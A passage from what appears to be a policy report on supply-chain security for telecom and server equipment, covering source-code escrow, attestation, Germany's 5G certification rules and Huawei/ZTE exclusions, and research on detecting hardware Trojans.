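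The authority that runs a scheme decides how long an audit or a laboratory report remains valid. Each report covers one release of the product, and a new release needs a new evaluation, which is awkward for software that changes often. The German industry association Bitkom wrote in *NESAS CCS-GI* (2025) that suppliers usually update the software of their 5G core networks every three months and issue emergency patches in between. Bitkom represents the companies that would pay for the evaluations, so it has an interest in raising the problem, but an operator that may run only evaluated software will sometimes have to wait for a security fix.

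### Source-code escrow

Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. Customers usually receive only the binary, which is much harder to read. In source-code escrow, a supplier deposits the source code with a third party. Buyers use these deposits for two largely unrelated purposes.

Escrow for continuity protects a buyer whose supplier fails or stops supporting a product. An escrow agent stores the code and releases it to the buyer if an event named in the contract occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. The buyer can then fix flaws itself or pay somebody else to do it. The agent may check that the deposit is complete and may compile it, but it does not look for backdoors. The deposit goes out of date when the supplier issues a new version, unless the contract requires a fresh deposit each time.

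An escrow contract that releases source code only on bankruptcy does not protect a buyer against a healthy supplier that withholds updates on its government's orders. A buyer who has the source code and fixes a flaw may still find that the BMC rejects the new firmware because the maker has not signed it. The buyer therefore needs either the maker's signing key or a way to make the device accept the buyer's own key. A maker has good reason not to deposit its key, because anyone who stole it from the escrow agent could sign malicious firmware for every customer. Letting each customer install its own key is safer, but the maker has to design the device for that from the start.

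Escrow for inspection lets examiners read the source code while the supplier is still in business. The examiners may work for a government, for the buyer or at an inspection centre that the supplier pays for. They look for programming errors and undocumented functions. If they find nothing, the buyer knows that they saw no problem in the files they read. This is evidence about a device only if the device runs a binary built from those files.

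A supplier could give inspectors clean source code but ship a binary built from different code, either deliberately or because it lost track of its versions. Inspectors can rule this out by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the binary on the device. The comparison is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible, because the tools insert the build time, folder names and other incidental details. Two builds of the same source code may then differ in thousands of places, and inspectors would have to explain every difference to be sure that none is a backdoor. Inspectors also need a compiler they trust, since a tampered compiler can add instructions that are not in the source code.

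### The UK's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain's experience with Huawei shows how much trouble the last step can cause. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes HCSEC as a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Its staff examined Huawei equipment used in British telecoms networks. An oversight board that included experts from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on the work to the national security adviser. HCSEC aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.

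The centre had the source code, but Huawei could not reliably build the same binary from it twice, so the inspectors could not show that the software in British networks matched the code they had read. Commsrisk, a telecoms risk website, quotes the board's conclusion that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. The NCSC wanted repeatable builds for all Huawei products in the country, and wanted the centre to check that the binary matched the source code for every version in use. Huawei also had a problem that matching binaries would not have solved. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the company had too little control over security-critical software from other companies, some of which was about to lose long-term support.

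In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. These included unsafe functions, suppressed warnings from security tools and an unmanageable build process, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019). Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) saw progress on matching binaries to source code, but no overall improvement in engineering quality during 2020.

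The centre was evidently good at finding bad engineering, and British operators learned a great deal from its findings about unintended flaws but much less about tampering. Without a matching binary, a clean review would not have established what the equipment was running. The number of ordinary defects also made tampering harder to identify, because a deliberate backdoor could have been mistaken for one of them.

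### Supplier declarations

A supplier can also promise in writing that it is trustworthy. An authorised manager might declare that the product has no hidden means of access and that no law obliges the company to give customers' data to a foreign government. The buyer's lawyers or a ministry examine the wording and the manager's authority to sign, but nobody examines the product. The promise lasts as long as the contract or legal rule behind it, but a new owner or a new law in the supplier's home country could make it untrue at any time.

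A declaration should be judged as a legal instrument. If it proves untrue, the buyer may be able to cancel the contract and claim damages, and a regulator may be able to exclude the supplier for making a false declaration without proving who planted an implant. This gives a company with a lot of business in the buyer's country a reason to be careful about what it signs.

A supplier's signed statement is not technical evidence. A manager may sign in good faith without knowing what a bribed engineer has done. A supplier under government compulsion may be ordered to keep it secret, and a contract with a foreign customer will not protect the supplier's staff from prosecution at home. Damages cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. NESAS also requires signed statements from suppliers, but the auditors and the laboratory check them.

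### Attestation

Attestation is a way for an operator to find out which firmware a machine has loaded. The evidence consists of hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A typical system works as follows:

1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacture, the chip's maker gives each chip a unique secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can create them.
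2. **The first measurement.** When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program calculates the hash of the first stage of firmware, called its measurement, and stores it in a protected register before the stage starts to run.
3. **The later measurements.** Each stage measures the next one before starting it. Software cannot simply write over the register. It can only update it by the rule *new value = hash(old value, new measurement)*, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. Malicious firmware that loads at a late stage cannot remove its own measurement.
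4. **The signed report.** A verifier, which is usually a separate computer under the operator's control, sends the device a random number. The device signs this number together with its measurements. An attacker therefore cannot record an honest report and send it again later, because the next random number will be different.
5. **The comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the chip's certificate. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved firmware. If they differ, the operator can keep the machine off the network.

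An attestation report supports only the claim that a chip with a certain key loaded certain files when it last started. The operator needs a new report after every restart or update, but this takes little effort because the process is automatic.

Attestation exposes firmware changes made after signing, but it does not protect against a malicious signer or an insider who can get a malicious file signed, because the reference values normally come from the company that makes the firmware. If a warehouse worker overwrites a server's BMC firmware with an altered copy, the copy's hash differs from the maker's reference value and the verifier raises an alarm. If the maker puts the same alteration into an official release, signs it and publishes the new hash, the measurement matches and the verifier accepts the machine.

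Attestation can miss other attacks. Someone who exploits a flaw in running firmware may leave the stored files, and so their hashes, unchanged. An extra component on the board will not appear in the report if no stage measures it. Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who copied the key at the packaging plant could use it to sign a false report on another computer.

An operator can make attestation more trustworthy by getting the reference values from someone other than the maker. Independent inspectors can read the source code, build the firmware from it and publish the hash of the result, which the verifier compares with the hash each machine reports. If the maker sent one customer a special version, the hashes would not match. To avoid a mismatch, the maker would have to hide the backdoor in the source code it gave the inspectors, who might notice it.

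### Component certificates

A component certificate lists the parts in a server when it left the factory. The manufacturer records the board, processors, memory modules and other parts with their serial numbers, signs the list and links it to a security chip in the server. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a program that reads the identities of the installed parts and compares them with the list. Despite the name, this is not certification, because no outside body has examined the parts.

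The comparison can reveal that someone swapped a module in transit or replaced the whole server with one that lacks the original security chip. It is less reliable against a counterfeit that reports a copied serial number. Some components have their own secret keys and can prove their identity as in attestation, which makes them much harder to imitate. The comparison will not detect a small chip that someone has soldered to the board if the chip does not identify itself.

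The list also depends on the factory's security, because if a worker fits a counterfeit part before the manufacturer draws up the list, the certificate will record it as genuine. The certificate goes out of date when a technician replaces a part, so the operator has to add a signed record of each repair.

### A BMC firmware image as an example

Suppose a server maker buys BMC firmware from a specialist company, adapts it and prepares to release it as version 2.1. Auditors first study how both companies work, using a method like NESAS's. They find that the server maker reviews its own changes but receives part of the specialist's code only as a binary, which it cannot review properly. The server maker then obtains the source code for that part.

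A laboratory then evaluates the firmware under the Common Criteria at level 4. It finds a way to bypass the login, similar to the flaw Eclypsium found in MegaRAC. The maker fixes it, and the certificate covers the fixed version. Inspectors read the source code, compile it and get the same file the maker intends to ship, apart from the signature. They record the file's hash. The maker deposits the source code with an escrow agent and signs a declaration that the firmware has no hidden functions. The factory installs version 2.1 and lists the BMC and the other parts in a component certificate.

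If someone opens a server on its way to the data centre and rewrites the BMC's firmware, the component certificate still matches because the parts are the same. The laboratory's certificate is also still valid, but it covers firmware version 2.1, which this server no longer runs. Attestation reveals the change when the server first starts if the BMC has a protected key and measures its own firmware, but not every BMC does both.

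Six months later, the maker's home government orders it to put a backdoor into version 2.2 and to send that file to this operator alone. The file has a valid signature and the maker supplies a matching reference value, so the file passes attestation. The certificate does not cover version 2.2. The maker has broken its promise, but the operator cannot tell. The inspectors have the best chance of catching the backdoor if they rebuild version 2.2 from source code before anybody installs it. If the maker has given them clean source code, the file they build will differ from the one the operator received. If it has given them the source code that contains the backdoor, they may find it or may take it for an ordinary mistake. In the meantime, the operator goes without any urgent fixes in the update.

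The government might instead order the maker to stop issuing updates. The inspectors, certificates and verifier would not help then, and the operator would depend on the escrow deposit. The operator can write its own version 2.2, but the BMC will run that version only if the BMC accepts a key that the operator controls.

### Instruments and threats

The table below compares the instruments against the four threats, assuming that people carry out each procedure competently. It does not cover how often testers find what they are looking for.

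| Instrument | Compelled supplier | Insider | Interdiction or substitution | Unintended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Weak, since evaluators rely on the supplier's documents and see one version | Some protection from level 3, through controls at the development site | Checks delivery procedures from level 2, but not each shipment | Good for the functions and version evaluated |
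| NESAS | Weak, and the GSMA gives no guarantee against backdoors | Some protection, through code review and control of changes | Lets operators check that software is genuine, but not each device's hardware | Good for the release tested |
| Escrow for continuity | Helps if support stops and the device accepts the buyer's firmware | None | None | Lets the buyer fix flaws after the supplier has gone |
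| Source inspection with a matching build | Exposes a binary that differs from the source; may miss a disguised backdoor | The same as for a compelled supplier | Provides a trustworthy hash for checking delivered firmware | Good, if the inspectors have enough time |
| Supplier declaration | Legal remedies afterwards, if anyone discovers the breach | Legal remedies, if the wording covers employees | Usually none | May oblige the supplier to provide fixes |
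| Attestation | None if the supplier signs the altered firmware | Exposes changes after signing, but not those of an insider who can get files signed | Exposes altered firmware and devices without a genuine key, but not all added hardware | Shows which machines run a version with a known flaw |
| Component certificate | None | Exposes parts exchanged after the factory made its list | Exposes exchanged parts, unless they imitate the originals | Helps to locate parts with a known flaw |

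## Germany's certification rules and its power to prohibit

Since 2021, Germany's second IT Security Act has required 5G network operators to use certified products for their most sensitive functions. It also lets the interior ministry prohibit those products on grounds that laboratory tests cannot assess. The dispute over Huawei prompted the law, which became known as the "Lex Huawei", but the certification requirement covers products from European and American makers too.

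### The design of 2021

The rules apply to critical components, which the 2021 law defines as hardware or software products that perform a function on an official list and whose failure could seriously impair the network or endanger public safety. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, wrote the list for 5G. According to the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2021), a sector without such a definition had no critical components, so the regulator's choices decided how far the law reached.

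Most of the functions the agency chose belong to the core of the network. Heuking's *The German Federal Network Agency activates “Lex Huawei”* (2021), a law firm's commentary, mentions authenticating users, managing their sessions, carrying and storing their data, and connecting to other operators' networks. For the radio network (the base stations and the software that controls them), the agency listed only "5G-RAN Management", according to Briegleb's *5G*, a report for the technology site heise. For some functions, including 5G-RAN Management, an operator could avoid the rules by documenting that a product was not critical in its particular use.

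Four things had to happen before an operator could safely rely on a new critical component:

1. The operator notified the interior ministry that it planned to use the component.
2. The manufacturer gave the operator a guarantee declaration. In it, the manufacturer stated whether and how it could ensure that the component had no technical features suited to sabotage or espionage.
3. A recognised body tested and certified the component.
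4. The ministry considered whether using the component would probably impair public order or security, and could prohibit it if so.

The certification duty is in the Telecommunications Act, now as section 165(4). The other rules were in section 9b of the BSI Act, the law that governs Germany's information security agency. Lawyers at the firm Heuking pointed out in 2021 that an operator needed the certificate regardless of the ministry's view of the component. The ministry could also prohibit a certified component.

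The ministry could act against equipment already in service as well as planned purchases. Pinsent Masons' *German ministry begins 5G network component security review* quotes the telecoms lawyer Rebecca Trampe-Berger, who read section 9b as allowing a ban on one component at a time, each with its own justification. To prohibit all of a manufacturer's critical components, the ministry had to show a severe lack of trustworthiness, which the law defined through specific breaches of duty by the manufacturer. A false guarantee declaration was such a breach, so it could extend a case against one component to all of the manufacturer's critical components. Exposure to orders from a foreign government was not a breach, and on Trampe-Berger's reading it could justify prohibiting a particular component but not everything the company made.

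### Matching products to certificates

The BSI's technical guideline TR-03163 sets out how a manufacturer obtains the certificate. BSI's *Public 5G Networks* names three schemes: the Common Criteria, the German version of NESAS, and BSZ (*Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung*, accelerated security certification), in which a laboratory has a fixed time to test a product. The standard functions of a mobile network are generally certified under NESAS, management and virtualisation software under the Common Criteria, and transport equipment such as routers under BSZ.

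An annex to the guideline assigns each category of product to a scheme, and the manufacturer cannot choose another. The industry association Bitkom complained in January 2025 that a product with a valid certificate from a different scheme would have to be certified again. It also objected to how the German version of NESAS treats core networks. A large operator often buys the application from one company and runs it on virtualisation software from another, and the scheme calls for certifying each operator's particular combinations of the two. That makes some technical sense, because a secure application can be insecure on a badly configured platform, but it multiplies the work.

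Certification became mandatory on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, the BSI's website listed only three laboratories for its NESAS scheme, and Bitkom said the process had hardly been tried. Bitkom warned that a shortage of laboratories or certified products could freeze German 5G networks as they stood on 31 December 2025, and asked the government to postpone the deadline. The government kept the deadline, but products for which the BSI still had to write technical requirements get two more years from the date those requirements are published.

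The duty has a large gap because it applies before a component's first use. Operators need no certificate for equipment already in their networks, which includes a great deal of Huawei's. However, Bitkom's *Überarbeitung des Katalogs von Sicherheitsanforderungen* (2026) interprets "first use" to include installing new software or a new hardware part in an existing product, and asks the regulator to confirm this. If that is right, an old base station could run without a certificate only until somebody updated it. The security law would then create a bad incentive for operators to put off updates.

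### The review of Huawei and ZTE

Before certification had started, the interior ministry opened a review of Huawei and ZTE components in 5G networks under section 9b(4), which concerned equipment already in use. When the CDU/CSU group in parliament asked about the review, the government replied that "the primary focus lies on a security policy prognosis". Trampe-Berger found this remarkable because she saw no such priority in the structure of section 9b.

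*Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024), the interior ministry's (BMI) announcement of the outcome, lists the questions officials examined, none of which they could have answered with a certificate: whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer had taken part in activities harmful to the security of Germany or its allies, and whether using the components fitted German, EU and NATO security policy.

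On 11 July 2024 the ministry announced contracts in which Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica agreed to remove all critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They also agreed to replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems, which control the radio and transport networks, with other manufacturers' products by the end of 2029. In return, the ministry closed its review.

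These were negotiated exclusions, and the ministry had still not formally used its power to prohibit when parliament debated a new law in November 2025, according to Mobile Europe's *Germany finally takes decisive action on Chinese net equipment providers*. The ministry probably had legal reasons to prefer a contract, since an order covering most of what two companies had sold to three operators might have exceeded the limits that Trampe-Berger described. An order might also have been expensive, since the Bundestag's research service was looking into whether operators could claim compensation for a prohibition. The operators, who had resisted for years, got a long timetable and kept most of their base stations.

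The compromise makes some sense against a compelled supplier, because it covers the core and the management systems, which can reconfigure thousands of base stations from one place. But the base stations still run Huawei's firmware, and Huawei writes the updates. Another company's management software may let an operator decide when to install an update, but it doesn't show what the update contains.

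In July 2024 the ministry had almost no certifications to consult. BSI's *Certified products according to NESAS CCS-GI* listed only one valid certificate, for a 5G base station made by ZTE, one of the two companies whose equipment the government was having removed. TÜV Informationstechnik had tested the base station, and its certificate is dated 20 January 2023 (BSI, 2023).

The contracts did not force anyone to discard the certified product, because they left base stations largely alone. There was more of a conflict over Huawei's network management software. atsec's *NESAS Product Evaluations*, the laboratory's list of its own work, includes a February 2024 entry for that software, evaluated under the GSMA's original scheme. Five months later, the operators promised to replace the critical functions of that kind of software. The evaluators and the ministry could both have been right, since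 the evaluators judged the product and the ministry judged the supplier.

The published grounds concern the suppliers. Technical findings may also have played a part, but outsiders can't check. According to heise online's *5G Security Network*, the government later refused to tell parliament whether it knew of security incidents or vulnerabilities involving Huawei components, citing state security. The Telecommunications Act provides for network audits every two years, but the results are also confidential.

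### The reform of November 2025

The Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* on 13 November 2025. The law implements an EU cybersecurity directive and rewrites the BSI Act. It moved the power to prohibit from section 9b to section 41 and made it simpler to use. The certification duty remains in section 165(4) of the Telecommunications Act.

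| | Section 9b (2021) | Section 41 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as critical in telecoms | Products performing functions on the Federal Network Agency's list | Products the interior ministry names by ordinance; the agency's list applies until then |
| Notice to the ministry before first use | Required | Not required, though operators report the types they use to the BSI |
| Guarantee declaration | Required | Not required |
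| Foreign state's influence on the manufacturer | Control by the state | Control, or an existing or possible duty to cooperate with the state |
| Extending a ban | To all of a manufacturer's critical components, after severe breaches of duty | To the same type of component from that manufacturer, at one operator or all of them |

The most important change for comparing bans with assurance is in how the law describes foreign influence. Under the 2021 law, the ministry could consider whether a government controlled the manufacturer, which let Huawei argue about who owned its shares. The ministry can now also consider whether a foreign state could oblige the manufacturer to cooperate with its authorities or armed forces. This is close to a statutory definition of a compelled supplier, and a private company that has done nothing wrong can meet it. Read literally, it would also cover many American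 companies. However, the ministry has discretion, and another listed factor is whether using the component serves the security interests of Germany, the EU or NATO, so officials can treat an American supplier differently.

The loss of the guarantee declaration fits this change. A manufacturer's promise was useful when the ministry needed a breach of duty before it could act against the whole company. Section 41 requires no breach, although the ministry may still consider past conduct and other signs that a manufacturer is untrustworthy. The reform removed a weak form of assurance from the law, and with it one of the few ways a manufacturer could put something on record in its own favour.

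The procedure also favours the ministry. It has to consult the foreign office and the ministry responsible for the sector before it prohibits anything, but it doesn't need their agreement. A ban takes effect even if the operator goes to court. Operators must supply the facts the ministry asks for and can be fined up to €5 million for withholding or falsifying them. The ministry can also name critical components in other sectors, including energy, health and transport, by ordinance if the responsible ministry agrees.

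The energy association BDEW wanted parliament to scrap the individual reviews in an earlier draft of the law and publish a list of untrustworthy manufacturers, because it thought the reviews slowed down grid construction and added no security. In *NIS-2-Umsetzungs- und Cybersicherheitsstärkungsgesetz*, a position paper on a cabinet draft, Huawei praised the government for not discriminating against companies by origin and argued that trust should rest on verifiable facts. Parliament did not adopt a list, so the ministry still has to conclude that using a particular component would probably harm public order or security before it can prohibit it. This fits the Advocate General's opinion in the Elisa Eesti case better than a list would, because she wanted authorities to assess the equipment as well as its origin. A general order covering every operator in the country would be harder to reconcile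 with her opinion, unless the ministry could show that the component posed much the same risk everywhere.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further than the statute. Shortly after the vote, Mobile Europe reported that he had told a Berlin conference he would not permit any components from China in the 6G network. Such a rule would exclude components because of their origin, regardless of certification or individual assessment.

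### The first certificate for the core

The BSI had run its NESAS programme since July 2022, but it issued its first certificate for a critical 5G core component only in 2026, after the duty had taken effect. The certificate went to the software company Mavenir for its network repository function, a directory through which the other parts of a 5G core find one another. Mavenir (2026) announced it on 16 June, and Fabian Hodouschek, the head of the BSI's certification body, confirmed in the announcement that it was the first of its kind. The laboratory, atsec, dates the evaluation to 1 April.

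A core network has many such functions, so a single certificate covered only a small part of what an operator needed. Mavenir was working on certifying the rest of its core products and expected to finish in the third quarter. *The Journey Begins*, by the laboratory atsec, describes a "first set" of completed BSI NESAS certifications for several suppliers and presents it as proof that the scheme works. atsec earns money from evaluations and so has an interest in promoting the scheme, but the completed certifications do show that suppliers can get through the procedure.

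Bitkom was still unhappy in July, when its comments on another telecoms bill asked for a leaner and faster procedure that recognises international standards (Bitkom, 2026). The freeze it had feared does not seem to have happened by then. The exemption for installed equipment and the extra two years for some products may have prevented it. If so, the main strain will come later, as operators replace old equipment and the extra time runs out.

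### The proposal to list base stations

Meanwhile, the Federal Network Agency was preparing to extend the list of critical functions to base stations, which the 2024 contracts had largely left out. It published the draft for consultation on 3 November 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, and took comments until 16 January 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks*, the business daily Handelsblatt reported in November 2026 that the agency still planned the extension and that the interior ministry was preparing wider restrictions on Chinese equipment.

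The headline overstates the proposal. Listing a function makes the products that perform it critical. New base stations would then need certificates, and the ministry could prohibit base stations under section 41, but it would still have to decide to do so. A ministry spokesperson said it would use its legal powers if necessary. A ban on Huawei's and ZTE's base stations could push both companies out of the German market, because manufacturers sell integrated systems whose parts are not always interchangeable. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung would be the main alternatives.

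In its *Stellungnahme zu dem von der BNetzA vorgelegten Entwurfs des Katalogs von Sicherheitsanforderungen* (2026), the industry association eco objected that nothing in the technology had changed to justify the extension, and that base stations still perform only limited functions under international standards. The agency regards base stations as central security and control elements and worries about attacks that could disrupt service across regions, for instance through a foreign state's influence.

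Eco has a point about the individual device, because one failed base station affects only the phones around it, and a neighbouring station can often take over. But a manufacturer that supplies thousands of base stations can send all of them the same faulty update. The agency's concern is therefore strongest for a supplier acting under compulsion, and much weaker for a thief or a careless technician who can reach one mast. That concern would have been just as strong in 2021, when the agency listed only the management of the radio network, so eco is right that technology does not explain the change. The ministry's spokesperson attributed the change to a turning point in security policy that called for a reassessment of dependencies.

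All the operators rejected the listing as disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put service quality at risk. Telekom also assumes that the 2024 agreement still holds. Bitkom had already asked the agency to respect the contracts and to keep the rule that let operators show that a product was not critical in its particular use. The draft would abolish that rule, which in Bitkom's view would make every component of a 5G network critical. The operators have a fair complaint, because they planned investments around a deal with the government, and a ban on base stations two years later would make them pay for a second round of replacement. It is unclear whether the contracts legally prevent the ministry from going further.

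In July 2024, the only product with a valid German NESAS certificate was a ZTE base station. Oddly, the proposal would also let the ministry prohibit this type of equipment, which was the first type the BSI certified among the entries on its list.

### Failure of certification or a separate test?

The order of events suggests that Germany's bans were not a response to failures in certification. The operators agreed to the exclusions 18 months before certification became mandatory and about two years before the first certificate for a core component was announced, so the scheme could not already have missed a backdoor in Huawei's core equipment. The government has not publicly claimed that a certified product turned out to be compromised, and its later decisions don't look like a loss of faith in certification. It kept the deadline against the industry's wishes, and the listing of base stations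 would extend the certification requirement to many more products.

Alternatively, certification and prohibition may have been meant to serve different purposes from the start. The 2021 law supports this reading quite well, since it put the two in separate statutes, gave them to separate authorities and made neither depend on the other's result. The BSI describes its task as proving the "objective security properties" of components, whereas the ministry was to consider foreign control and security policy.

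But the two procedures were never completely separate. The same list of functions triggered both, and section 9b also counted breaches of duty against a manufacturer, including technical ones such as failing to deal properly with vulnerabilities. In 2021 the government did not act as though it had already decided to exclude anyone. Heuking's lawyers thought parliament had postponed the political decision on Huawei, and the certification rules let ministers look active in the meantime. The main change afterwards was that the government became more willing to judge suppliers, first through contracts and then through a law that made such judgments easier.

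The BSI took almost four years from the start of its NESAS programme to certify a core component, so ministers who wanted technical evidence in 2024 would have found very little. Better evidence might have influenced how much equipment they left in place, or how long they gave operators to remove the rest. It is much less likely to have changed the decision about the core, because the ministry's published criteria did not include any test results.

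## What testing can detect in chips, boards and firmware

German officials would still have faced the limits of testing if they had waited for more results before deciding about Huawei. Some of these limits are mathematical, and no laboratory can overcome them. Others are practical, such as the cost of looking inside a chip, and change as methods improve.

### Limits of principle

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a backdoor can survive in a program whose source code is clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture when he accepted the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. His attack goes through the compiler:

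1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. They recognise the Unix login program and compile it wrongly, so that it also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice those lines. The attacker therefore adds a second piece, which recognises the compiler's own source code and puts both pieces back whenever somebody compiles a new compiler.
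3. The attacker compiles all this once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both pieces from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but every compiler built with the compromised one contains the backdoor and passes it on to the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that the same trick would work in other tools and even in microcode (the instructions built into a processor), and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels.

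The lecture's subtitle suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than checking it, which is close to the reasoning behind vendor bans. But the example is also a problem for bans, because honest programmers could unknowingly ship a login program with a backdoor inserted by a compiler they got from somebody else.

Diverse double-compiling is a countermeasure to this attack. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the build is reproducible and the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, the final file is identical to the suspect compiler's binary. Hidden code makes the two files differ unless the second compiler contains it too.

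In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (2018), Olav Lysne asks whether a buyer can verify equipment from an untrusted vendor at all. He observes that people discussing cyber security usually assume the manufacturer will help its customers against outsiders, an assumption that fails if the manufacturer is the attacker.

The theory of computation shows that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever leak a secret key. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, leaks the key if the checker classifies it as safe, and otherwise does not leak it. Either result would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

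This result rules out a general method, but individual checks can still be useful. An inspector may still be able to verify one particular program, especially if the maker wrote it to be easy to check. The result also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Because a real device has finite memory, a tester could in theory try everything, but the number of possibilities soon becomes impractical. If an implant stays dormant until it receives one particular 64-bit value, there are about 18 billion billion values to try, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need up to 585 years. Someone who examined the circuit might still notice the part that checks for the value. Only experiments can establish how useful such checks are.

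### Comparing chips with their design files

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested how well they could find hardware Trojans, or implants in chips, by comparing pictures of a chip with its design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed chips and had them manufactured in four generations of technology, with nominal sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller is newer). Nobody could add an implant to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. Each alteration left a small difference between file and chip, as a real implant would. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

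The researchers stripped the chips down chemically and mechanically and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with an electron microscope. These layers contain the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a logical operation. Software aligned the pictures with the design files and compared them cell by cell. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one in the three older generations, and missed three at 28 nanometres. It also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, few enough for people to check by hand.

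The original method was worse at finding some kinds of change than its overall rate suggests. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the pictures and looked separately at the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another, six in each generation. At 28 nanometres, the original method found only three of the six.

Puschner's team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would solve the problem. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues compared the types of cell. The tiny vertical connections in a cell appear as bright spots in the pictures. The researchers averaged the positions of the spots over 50 copies of each type to remove noise. They then scored the similarity of the patterns, from 0 to 1, for pairs of types with the same width but different functions, which an attacker could swap without disturbing the layout. The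 average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the older generations but 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical patterns, so better pictures of the same spots would not distinguish them.

| Generation | Replaced cells found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Replaced cells found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method | Pairs with identical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
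| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The 2026 method found all 24 replacements, though at 65 nanometres it misclassified bright blemishes in the images as connections, which produced thousands of false alarms. However, Puschner's team had chosen its replacements at random, which a knowledgeable attacker wouldn't do. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within the five identical pairs, their method missed most of them. They also designed, but never manufactured, a processor in which swapping two or three look-alike cells gave every program full privileges. The detection rate of 37 out of 40 is therefore probably too high for skilled attackers, though it is a fair estimate for careless or unlucky ones.

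One defence is to leave out of the design any cells that could be mistaken for one another. At 28 nanometres, this meant excluding nine types of cell, and it worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05% each. Only the chip's designer can do this, and only before manufacture. Other changes alter the chemical treatment of the silicon but not the shapes, so ordinary images do not show them. Special microscope techniques can, but Dorschel and colleagues expect covering a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult.

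The chips in current AI servers are several generations newer than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they are extrapolating from data that included only one set of cells at 28 nanometres and none from later generations.

The comparison also works only if the design file is free of implants. It therefore suits a designer worried about the fab or the mask maker. If the designer is itself the compelled supplier, its file will already contain the implant and will match the chip.

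### Looking at boards and measuring them

Extra chips on a board can be hard to detect, even though a board's features are much larger than a chip's. *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), a study of tampering in production by the German microelectronics institute IHP for the BSI, reports an experiment on a laptop's mainboard. Researchers hid additional chips under ordinary components to test whether optical checks on delivery would catch them. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope, and X-rays were little better because a board contains many layers of metal. Solder points and extra wiring can reveal an added chip, but some ways of attaching it leave almost no visible trace.

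These experiments tested how well someone could hide a chip, which is easier than hiding a working one, because a working implant needs power and a connection to a useful signal. *Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024) reports similar experiments that used optical and X-ray images and non-functional devices. An implant that goes unnoticed under a microscope may still disturb the board's electrical behaviour.

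More recently, some researchers have looked for that disturbance by measuring impedance, a circuit's resistance to alternating current. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains why this might reveal an implant. The large metal sheets that supply power to a board resonate at certain frequencies, which depend on the board's dimensions. Near those frequencies, even a small addition can change the impedance measurably. A tester could therefore compare the impedance of a delivered board with that of a clean one of the same model, without damaging either.

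Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose a similar test for microcontrollers, the small processors that control individual functions of a device. They record how much power a microcontroller draws as it runs a fixed task, and train a machine-learning model on recordings from clean units. The model then flags units whose power draw differs. Because the training uses no examples of tampering, testers don't need to know in advance what an implant looks like.

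Thummala and colleagues intend power measurement to fill a gap between ordinary acceptance tests and forensic examination. Acceptance tests are quick but miss a dormant implant, because the device still works as it should. Forensic examination can find the implant but takes days to weeks per device. Measuring power is a sensible compromise, but the proof of concept used a simple microcontroller. A large accelerator draws far more power and its consumption varies more, so a small implant would probably be harder to detect.

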